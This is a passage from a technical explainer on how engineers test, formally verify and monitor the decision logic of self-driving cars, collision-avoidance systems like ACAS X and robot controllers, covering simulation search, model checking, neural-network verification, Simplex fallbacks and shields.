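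In a separate nine-hour comparison, random testing found 40% as many distinct faults as SafePlanner. Removing either the structured scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the number of faults SafePlanner found by 30%. The tests used one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, with no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so the results are weak evidence of how Apollo would behave in a busy city.

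### Harmless changes and hypothetical objects

Metamorphic tests, which compare related runs of the same software, are simpler when engineers control the world model directly. They can move the whole scene 100 metres east, list the objects in a different order or add a parked car behind a solid wall. None of these changes should alter the action. If reordering the list makes the car brake, engineers have found a fault without having to decide whether braking was right. The added car, like PlanFuzz's boxes beside the road, is a valid test only if it is irrelevant to the decision.

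Engineers can also insert an object at many positions and map where it changes the action. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, call the result a decision-sensitivity field. If π(S) is the planner's action in scene S, and o is a hypothetical object with position and motion x, the field is:

Z(S) = all x for which π(S with o added) ≠ π(S)

The field was developed to save computation by examining only the parts of a camera image where an undetected object would matter. Engineers can also use this map to test the planner by comparing it with the places where an object should matter.

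The braking controller in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) considers only objects that overlap a 2.4-metre-wide corridor ahead and calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres behind the nearest one. For a car travelling at speed v and an object at distance d, the required deceleration is v²/(2(d − 2)). If the car travels at 10 metres per second and starts to brake when the required deceleration reaches 2 metres per second squared, an object can trigger braking when it is up to 27 metres ahead, because 100/(2 × 25) = 2.

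The map for this controller is a narrow strip. A cyclist riding towards the strip from 3 metres to one side does not affect the controller's action until she overlaps it, although a careful driver would already slow down. An engineer can see this gap on the map without first thinking of the cyclist. The map can miss small gaps between the positions tried, and it covers only one object at a time. Two objects might each leave the action unchanged but alter it together, for example by blocking the only two ways around an obstacle.

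### Retesting after every release

Regression testing means rerunning old scenes after a software change to check that the system still handles them. Engineers run the old and new releases on the same scenes and review every case in which the decision differs. If the decision changes in 3% of 10,000 scenes, they have 300 cases to review. Many of those changes will be harmless or intended, so an automatic test oracle has to sort them first.

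Rerunning each scene once may not be enough, because some planners choose partly at random and small timing differences can change a simulation. If a fault causes a failure in 10% of runs, a single rerun will miss it 90% of the time. It takes 22 reruns to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The library has to cover decisions that the changed module does not make, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed when a new prediction method exposed an old ranking. Even a clear improvement to another module can make decisions worse. Pham Cong and Luong compared a detector setting that uses less compute with a more detailed one, and scored the resulting actions against the true scene. The score was the same in most frames, but among the frames where it differed, the more detailed setting led to a worse decision in 34–62% of cases, depending on the dataset and planner.

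In one frame, the software detected a bus at the detailed setting that it had missed at the less detailed one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. This mistake did not occur at the less detailed setting because the software had missed the bus. The study compared single decisions rather than whole drives, so it does not show how many collisions such changes would cause.

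Tests with perfect perception cannot reveal the unnecessary braking, because an update to the detector has no effect on the outcome when engineers always supply the true state. Engineers therefore need two sets of regression tests, one with true positions to isolate the decision logic and one with the outputs of the current perception software.

Repairs need to be tested in the same way. Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes they found in Apollo, all involving settings or faulty conditions, and saw no apparent side effects in later tests. They did not patch the faults in the path optimiser, because changing it could make Apollo fail in scenes it already handled correctly.

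One version of adaptive stress testing compares releases by running two systems through the same encounter and rewarding the search when only one fails. This can reveal new weaknesses that no stored scene contains. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was designed to replace.

### Duplicates, realism and unavoidable crashes

Many failures can come from a few faults. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 groups by details such as the error message and the type of failure, and then traced these to 15 causes. One cause, a failure to turn at intersections, accounted for 88 of the 520. A search that rewards hazardous scenes tends to find the same fault repeatedly, so engineers compare search methods by the number of distinct causes they find. Kim and colleagues did the final sorting by hand, so another team might have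 counted a different number of causes.

Realism is harder to judge. A search can make a cyclist accelerate faster than any human, or make every nearby driver attack the tested car. Engineers can keep scenarios realistic by setting physical limits, training the other vehicles on recorded driving, or using a probability model, as in adaptive stress testing. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains adversarial traffic for nuPlan and allows at most two hostile vehicles at a time. However, a search strictly limited to common behaviour would never produce rare situations such as a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

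Some failures were beyond any planner's control. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 collisions on Val14 for which nuPlan had blamed Mosaic:

| Cause | Collisions |
|---|---|
| The scenario began in a collision or immediately before an unavoidable one | 5 |
| nuPlan replayed a false or unstable detection as if it were a real object | 5 |
| Mosaic's simple forecast or noise in the recorded positions | 4 |
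| The other vehicle caused the collision | 2 |

So at most four of the 16 point to a weakness in Mosaic's decisions. The false detections also show that nuPlan's "true" state comes from perception software, though this software is slower and more accurate than any a car can run while driving.

Testers can screen out unavoidable crashes by checking whether another planner, or a model of a careful driver, could have escaped. If it could, the crash was avoidable. If it could not, that proves little, because it may share the tested planner's weakness. In HUGSIM's scenes with cars that steer at the tested vehicle, the best textbook planner scored 12.9 and UniAD scored 13.9, but those crashes may still have been avoidable.

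The answer can also depend on when the test begins. A car travelling at 18 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision. If the car had approached the van at 12 metres per second, it would have needed only about 10 metres. A test that starts when the pedestrian appears would classify the crash as unavoidable, while one that starts five seconds earlier would count the approach speed as a decision error.

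## Proving properties of decision logic

Simulated tests can reveal faults in a planner, but they cannot show that none remain. Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system has a certain property in every case that a model of the system allows.

### Searching every path

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between "wait" and "proceed" once a second. Its program stores whether the robot believes there is an obstacle ahead and how many seconds in a row it has waited, up to a maximum of two. To keep the robot from getting stuck, the programmer writes three rules, which the program tries in order:

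1. If the count is two, proceed and reset the count to zero.
2. If the robot believes there is an obstacle, wait and add one to the count.
3. Otherwise, proceed and reset the count to zero.

The engineers want to prove that the robot never selects "proceed" when it believes an obstacle is present. With two possible beliefs and three possible counts, the program has six states.

| Believed situation | Count | Action | Next count |
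|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | Proceed | 0 |
| Clear | 1 | Proceed | 0 |
| Clear | 2 | Proceed | 0 |
| Obstacle | 0 | Wait | 1 |
| Obstacle | 1 | Wait | 2 |
| Obstacle | 2 | Proceed: violation | 0 |

A model checker is a program that follows every possible transition from the initial state. Here the count starts at zero, and the belief can change or stay the same after each action. If the robot believes for three seconds in a row that there is an obstacle, it waits, waits again and then drives at the obstacle. The model checker reports this path as a counterexample. Tests in which every obstacle moved away within two seconds would have missed it.

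Putting the second rule first and stopping the count at two fixes the fault. The model checker then visits all six of the program's states and finds no violation, which proves the property for belief sequences of any length.

The main difficulty is that each extra true-or-false belief can double the number of states, so adding 30 beliefs to this small program could produce 6.4 billion states. Model checking can still be practical for a narrow decision. In *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Realtime Overtaking Planning* (2021), a simulated car used a model checker called Spin to find a collision-free way to overtake on a straight two-way road.

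### What an agent chooses, given its beliefs

The property in the robot example concerns what the robot believes, so the proof holds even if its sensors are wrong. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) apply this idea to rational agents, which are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, rather than trying to prove that nothing bad ever happens. For the car at the roundabout, this would mean proving that it never enters while its world model contains a cyclist with priority, but the proof would not cover a cyclist the sensors had missed.

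In this method, the model checker tries every combination of the inputs that the researchers include, even nonsensical ones, whereas a perfect-perception test uses only true states. For a cruise-control agent, the combinations included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. In both methods, a violation is due to the decision logic.

One of their case studies was a satellite that had to take up a position in a formation. It had thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines, and its agent could switch lines if one burst. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on equipment in a test facility.

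With no thruster failures, the model checker examined 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, it examined 16,609 states in 1 hour and 19 minutes. It proved that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken.

The analysis also revealed missing plans that simulation and physical testing had not. For example, the agent needed extra plans for when a thruster broke after the agent had aborted a manoeuvre, and for when a thruster it had just repaired broke again. A stronger property, which covered successful repairs, produced too many states to check with three thrusters, so the researchers checked it for failures of only one thruster.

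Proving that an agent achieves something in the real world requires further assumptions. In another example, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot will find the person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. The proof fails if the person can move, because they could enter a square that the robot has already searched.

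The agent's beliefs can also include wrong estimates of harm. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and Alves, 2017) describes how to verify that a car agent in a simple grid world picks the less damaging obstacle when it cannot avoid a crash. A car that rated a utility pole as almost harmless, as a Waymo car did in 2024, could satisfy this property and still choose to hit the pole.

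### Checking the ACAS X table

ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system that researchers also examined with adaptive stress testing, chooses its advice using a table of scores computed by optimisation, rather than readable plans like these. The optimisation gives a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small penalty to each piece of advice, because advice disturbs the pilot. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and generally picks the advice with the best score. It has 16 main advisories and can also report "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need not do anything. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) explains that some advisories are mild, such as "do not descend", while others require a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute.

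In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first defined safe advice without using the table. They calculated the path of an aircraft whose pilot does the least the advice requires. The advice is safe if the other aircraft stays clear of this path and every other path the advice permits.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. Another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same height, closing the gap at 800 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum acceleration, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds, when it has climbed 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to have climbed 100 feet. The other aircraft must still be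 at least 500 feet away at that point, so the advice is safe only if the initial gap was at least 500 + 800 × 5.55 ≈ 4,900 feet. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the initial gap must be at least about 8,900 feet.

The researchers expressed such conditions as general formulas and used a theorem prover to show that advice satisfying them prevents a near mid-air collision in their model. They then compared the formulas with the advice at every point stored in the table, excluding an advisory that ACAS X uses when several aircraft are nearby. The results below assume that the pilot responds after three seconds.

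| Result | Points in the table | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice, or no safe advice available | 633,430,949,641 | 97.7% |
| Unsafe advice although safe advice was available | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |
| Total | 648,591,384,375 | 100% |

The 2.3% is not the chance of a collision, because some points in the table represent situations that aircraft rarely encounter. The percentage also depends on which points the researchers include. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) limited this check to the roughly 196 billion points where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

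### Advice that creates a collision course

In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approaching each other at 180 feet per second. The first is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the second is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When they pass each other after about 22 seconds, the first aircraft is about 1,000 feet above the second.

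ACAS X instead advises the first pilot not to climb. If she responds with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, her aircraft gains another 155 feet before leveling off. By the time the two aircraft pass, the second has descended 1,111 feet and is 89 feet above the first's starting height. The advice has therefore caused a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft about 66 feet apart vertically.

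The check used exact positions and speeds, so sensor errors could not have caused this. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet. These are prediction errors, and therefore decision errors. As a result, the developers of ACAS X began to improve the estimates. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had earlier checked about 4.5 million head-on situations in the previous version of the table. They reported that simulation had also revealed unexpected behaviour of this kind.

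Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious than they appear, because the first check assumes that the pilot follows the same advice forever. ACAS X often starts with mild advice, or none, and strengthens it later if necessary. The 2016 study therefore added a second category, "safeable" advice, which may be unsafe by itself but leaves time for later advice to prevent a collision. Between 32 million and 899 million points in the table failed this weaker test even though a safeable alternative existed, depending on the assumed pilot response. The higher figure is about 0.14% of the table.

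In one of these cases, the pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 300 feet above and 1,500 feet away, is descending at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. Later advice cannot prevent the conflict, because the strongest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute and a reversal to a climb would come too late. If ACAS X had advised a climb at the outset, the conflict could still have been avoided.

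Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the researchers proved that advice that meets their conditions is safe in the model, but not that all other advice is dangerous. They gave counterexamples to the ACAS X team to use as stress tests for the full system, which also applies corrections that are not in the table.

### Between the points of the table

The researchers checked every stored point for the advisories they covered, but they call the comparison a thorough test and "not a verification". Aircraft are usually between these points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. Suppose three advisories have the following scores at two neighbouring points.

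| Advisory | Score at first point | Score halfway | Score at second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Do not climb | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system selects "Do not climb" halfway between the two stored points, although it selects different advice at each of them. If "Do not climb" is unsafe there, checking only the stored points will miss the danger. The safety formulas apply at any position, so researchers could use them to check whole regions, but they would also need to work out which advice the system selects where.

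### Proving a neural network right or wrong

ACAS Xu, a version of the system for unmanned aircraft, uses tables that take up 2 gigabytes. Neural networks that approximate these tables need only 2.4 megabytes and can run on older aircraft computers. (Both figures are from Claviere, 2020, *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*.) But a network may give different advice from the tables, so engineers have to verify the network separately.

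They specify a region of inputs and a property that the output must have throughout that region. Suppose a tiny network receives only the distance d to another aircraft, in kilometres, and reports "clear of conflict" whenever y is positive:

y = 4 × max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, 1 − d)

The property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict".

| Input region | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
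| 0 to 0.5 km | The property holds | The first term is zero, so y = d − 1, which is at most −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 km | The property fails | At 0.8 km, y = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 |

The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a common building block of neural networks. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once a verifier has fixed one of these two cases for every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a program cannot check them one by one.

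*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to avoid most of this work. The program searches the region for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if none exists. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's input and output to disagree, then repairs the disagreements as it searches. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that its developers used it to verify safety properties of a prototype ACAS Xu network.

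Many newer tools first calculate upper and lower bounds on the output. If the upper bound on y is negative, they have proved the property. Otherwise, they divide the problem into smaller parts and calculate tighter bounds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks ranged from the small ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, although a tool did not have to solve a problem to enter the competition.

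A typical property to prove about an image classifier is that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture do not change its label. This is much narrower than a requirement that a car never drive at a pedestrian. Some tools can also verify the behavior of a moving system controlled by a small network, such as whether a car keeps a safe distance over a set period.

The tools had a time limit for each problem and at most six hours for a whole set. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points because a false proof is worse than no proof. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

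### Every position that others could legally occupy

A proof about a car's decision logic also has to account for what other road users might do next. Reachability analysis calculates every position they could occupy under stated assumptions, without estimating how likely each position is.

At the roundabout, the cyclist is 12 metres from the crossing point and moving at 4 metres per second. Suppose she can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and brake at up to 3.

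| Time | Least distance travelled | Greatest distance travelled | Could she be at the crossing point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 4.5 m | No |
| 2 s | 2.7 m | 10 m | No |
| 3 s | 2.7 m | 16.5 m | Yes |

She could reach the crossing point in as little as 2.3 seconds. The car is 15 metres away from that point and moving at 5 metres per second, so it would have to accelerate hard to clear it before then. The car should therefore wait, even if the prediction stage gives a 99% probability that she will leave the roundabout.

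Without further limits, the set of positions another car could reach soon covers most of the road, and the automated car can hardly move. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) reduces the set by removing behaviour that breaks traffic rules. Where there is a no-passing sign, the method calculates a region certain to contain every legal movement of the other car. The smaller region makes it easier to find a safe path. But if the other driver overtakes illegally, the car may leave that region, and the guarantee no longer applies.

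Engineers can use the same calculation to check a decision by a learned system. *SanDRA* (2025) combines reachability analysis with model checking to check whether a car can carry out an action chosen by a language model without breaking traffic rules or colliding. The guarantee covers only road users whose behavior fits the assumptions in the rules and in the model used for the analysis.

### Proving the wrong thing

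A proof is useful only if the property captures what engineers want. After the repair, the delivery robot at the start of this section never drives at an obstacle it believes is there, but a robot that never moved would also satisfy this property. Engineers therefore also need to prove that the robot eventually proceeds when the way is clear. A property can also leave out a danger nobody thought of, such as reversing into a pickup while obeying a police officer's signal to stop.

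Verifiers can reply that writing a property down exactly makes it easier to criticise, and that they can also check the rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating traffic rules into a formal model and using a model checker to search for conflicts between them. Such a search might have found the conflict between Waymo's rules for school buses and its rules for making way, if the model allowed the software to conclude that a waiting car was in the way. It could not have detected that a rule was missing.

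The model of the world can also be wrong. The ACAS X proofs assume that neither aircraft turns and that the other aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate. Jeannin and colleagues defend this as a useful starting point because most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But the assumption is weakest when the advice matters most, because a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching may well turn.

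Dennis and colleagues argue that a proof can at least state such assumptions explicitly, whereas a detailed simulation may hide them in its code. Others can then challenge an assumption or measure how often it is false. The ACAS X formulas also treat the pilot's delay and acceleration as variables, so the researchers could test 16 combinations of assumptions without redoing the proof. Stating and varying assumptions makes a wrong one easier to find, but the proof still does not apply when an assumption is false.

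The most serious difficulty is that learned planners may be too large to verify, and their inputs may be too hard to describe. Engineers can specify ACAS Xu's inputs as a range of distances and speeds, but an end-to-end driving model such as Alpamayo-1.5 receives camera images. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a stopped car in the lane, and a faster verification tool would not provide one.

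Kaulen and colleagues describe a method in the tool NNV that scales better to larger networks but gives a weaker guarantee, only a probability that the property holds. Engineers can also build the controller from parts they have already verified. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a controller that switches between sequences of actions and, under the model's assumptions, always remains safe. Such a controller can change its priorities while it operates, but it can use only the actions in its library.

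Engineers can also leave the planner unverified and check each action it proposes, as in SanDRA. The planner can then be any size, but the check relies on the car's own world model and has to finish before the next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019).

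## Checking decisions while the system runs

Engineers call a program that checks a planner's commands in this way a runtime monitor. The monitor needs a safe alternative to any command it rejects, and it has to reject the command early enough for that alternative to work.

### A verified fallback

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first, under a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A quick check then shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast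 program takes too long, the slow program sorts them instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

A driving command has no single right answer to check against, so the Simplex architecture checks only whether a verified fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the fallback can certainly do so. The complex planner may do anything inside this region, and the fallback takes over when the planner's next command would take the machine outside it.

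For example, a car might approach a stopped lorry at 10 metres per second while its planner keeps issuing commands to hold that speed. The fallback system brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks a command every half second, during which the car travels 5 metres.

| Time | Gap now | Gap after the proposed command | Fallback needs | Result |
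|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18 m | 13 m | 10 m | Approve |
| 0.5 s | 13 m | 8 m | 10 m | Reject and brake |

The car stops 3 metres short of the lorry. The rejected command would have left a gap of 8 metres, so it would not have caused a collision by itself. But the fallback would then have started too late, and the car would have hit the lorry at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) ≈ 4.5 metres per second. A monitor that rejects only commands that lead directly to a collision would therefore not have prevented this one. The calculation must also include delays. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the fallback needs 12 metres instead of 10.

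Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) describes a simulation in which F-16s collided when neural networks controlled them directly. With a Simplex check, they passed each other safely in a pattern like a roundabout.

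### The price of a cautious proof

The recoverable region is usually smaller than it could be because verification tools use conservative approximations. As a result, the fallback sometimes takes over earlier than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by attempting a new proof whenever the planner is about to leave the region. If the proof succeeds, the region grows and the planner stays in control.

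The test used a simulated racing car whose fallback steered towards the middle of the track and stopped. Over 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the fallback took over between 123 and 268 times, which is 0.8% to 1.8% of cycles. Keeping takeovers to 123 required 2,945 successful proofs, compared with 803 when there were 268 takeovers, so fewer takeovers meant more computation. A proof took up to a second on a desktop computer, compared with about 10 milliseconds for the basic check. If a proof isn't ready in time, the fallback has to drive until it is.

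The simulated car could change speed instantly. A real car needs room to brake, so its recoverable region would be smaller and the fallback would probably take over more often.

Returning control to the planner also causes problems. In another of their simulations, a controller kept trying to fill two water tanks, and the fallback kept closing the valve to prevent an overflow. When the tanks were nearly full, control switched rapidly between the two.

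### Shields for learned policies

A shield applies the same idea to single actions. In the version proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a program calculates in advance which actions could lead to a violation of a safety rule. The shield can either remove those actions from the policy's choices or let the policy choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

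The example is a 100-litre tank. While its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never fill completely or run dry.

Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but if 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out, the tank will contain 101 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore prohibits opening the valve above 93 litres, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. Such limits are found by treating the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. An action is safe only if the system can still avoid every violation afterwards, whatever the surroundings do. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

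The shield needs a model of the surroundings that covers everything that can happen, but it does not need a model of the policy, which can be a neural network of any size. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second and the model did not allow for it, the shield would permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow.

A policy trained behind a shield may also come to depend on it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, engineers can penalise the policy for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second method doesn't discourage the policy from choosing unsafe actions. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop choosing them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training.

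### Keeping an escape path ready

A car in traffic has too many possible states for a table of safe actions. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, instead verify one path at a time while the car drives:

1. The monitor calculates every position that the detected road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's path and adds a fail-safe path, which brings the car to a safe state, for example by braking to a stop.
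3. It checks the combined path against those positions, allowing for sensor noise and imprecise steering.
4. If the path passes, the car follows its first part and stores the rest. If no new path passes, the car follows the fail-safe path it stored earlier.

The car therefore never has to work out an escape path during an emergency, because the stored path already allows for every legal movement of the other road users, including any the planner didn't predict. The monitor also doesn't rely on the planner's forecast. It would have allowed for the car that stopped in front of the Zoox robotaxi with the overconfident forecast.

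In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The simulated car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other traffic. Althoff said in a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2020) that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

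Members of the group also tested the method in a real BMW, using a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car, and the fail-safe path stopped the BMW just in front of it.

Researchers recorded people driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich, then ran the monitor's checks on the recordings to find out how often it would intervene in ordinary traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.6%), and the researchers examined each failure.

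| Reason for the failed check | Number | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The world model was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The monitor had no right-of-way rules and expected others to turn across the car's path | 33 | Needless |
| The software failed to find a safe path that existed | 14 | Needless |
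| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Needless |

More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. That would have delayed the car only slightly, but the recordings can't show how drivers behind would have responded to the braking, because the monitor never controlled the car on this route.

Adding right-of-way rules would prevent many of these interventions but would also remove protection against drivers who ignore the rules. The assumptions about pedestrians involve the same compromise. In the verification framework's simulations, a pedestrian could accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Under that limit, someone standing at the kerb could move only 1.2 metres in two seconds, whereas a person who steps out at an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres.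 The monitor stops applying an assumption to a road user who breaks it, but by then the stored path may no longer be safe.

### Checks on vision-language-action robots

Researchers now put similar monitors behind the vision-language-action models that control robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned systems that engineers cannot yet verify completely.

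*WAtcher* (2026) compares two monitors for a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks, hangs up mugs and passes objects from hand to hand. One checks only for collisions, using exact geometry from the simulator. The other, Safe-Guard, has learned to check for several hazards. Both rejected the same share of planned movements. In 400 trials, the collision check reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but reduced cases in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced those cases to 25. The collision check had perfect information about the scene but did poorly on lost support because it checked only for collisions.

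A monitor can also hinder a robot's progress on its task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a monitor that receives its safety rules in natural language. In one task with a required order of steps, the robot succeeded in 52% of runs when the monitor picked the safe action closest to the planned one. When the monitor replaced the planned action with its own, success fell to 33% and the intervention rate rose from 32% to 49%, although the robot kept to the correct order slightly more often. In another task, the robot still collided in at least 44% of runs with either method.

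*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a correction can also put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover. The next proposal may then be worse, so the monitor has to intervene again. The paper's remedy is to train the robot on more varied demonstrations.

*SafeStage* (2026) uses the share of runs that are both successful and safe as its main measure, to avoid rewarding a robot that stays safe by hardly moving.

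### Faults that the monitor shares

A monitor that checks a planner's choices catches fewer dangerous ones if the two share errors. Suppose the planner makes one dangerous choice in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those. If the two fail independently, only one in 100,000 gets through. If a tenth of the dangerous choices come from an error that also makes the monitor miss them, the rate becomes 0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011, or about one in 9,000.

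The most obvious fault that a monitor can share with the system it checks is an error in the world model. The Munich monitor receives its list of obstacles from the car's own detection software, so it can approve a path through a cyclist whom that software has missed. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but the monitor may still depend on other parts of the system. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the things engineers must examine before they treat a monitor as independent.

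A monitor that uses the planner's ranking of goals will also approve the planner's wrong choice, even if its world model is perfect. If both rate a utility pole as harmless, the monitor will not block a path that hits it. Engineers can avoid this by giving the monitor its own short list of rules that no other goal may override.

The list also has to cover more than collisions. In its school-bus recall report to NHTSA, Waymo stated that the sensors designed to detect and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" while its cars drove past stopped buses. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors mainly check the next manoeuvre, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A monitor that checks only the next manoeuvre would let the drone in the earlier example keep surveying until it had too little battery to get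 home.

Each added rule creates more situations in which the fallback takes over, and the fallback must be safe under the new rule too. For example, stopping is a poor fallback if the car is in rising water.

### Asking a person

A remote human assistant can recognise situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a police traffic break. But people answer slowly, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres during a ten-second wait, so an assistant can't replace an automatic monitor in an emergency. An assistant can help with less urgent decisions, such as whether to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, but only if the car can wait safely for an answer.

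The system also has to recognise when it needs a person's help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a method called Ask Before You Act, in which a robot asks a person to correct it when its model is uncertain about the next action. The robot won't ask if the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low. Lowering the uncertainty threshold for asking produces more requests, but most of them may be needless. For example, if one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, and the robot asks about 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the others, then 100,000 decisions produce 90 useful requests and 999 needless ones. A person who approves about eleven requests for every one they should refuse may start to approve them automatically.

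A remote assistant can also share the system's errors. Someone who sees only the car's map of detected objects can't notice a cyclist missing from it, while someone who sees the camera images might. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button, which must stay safe however often they press it. For the same reason, a car should check a remote assistant's instruction to proceed just as it checks a command from its own planner.

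## Evidence from systems in service

Service on public roads can test a repair, but the results are hard to interpret, as two Waymo cases show. Waymo finished a repair meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave one of its cars a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had also repaired the way its cars handle freeway construction zones, but in October and November they again drove into closed lanes.

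### School buses after November 2025

Waymo told NHTSA that it sent out the school-bus repair between 5 and 17 November 2025, "following successful validation". The repair gave waiting for a school bus priority over making way for other vehicles.

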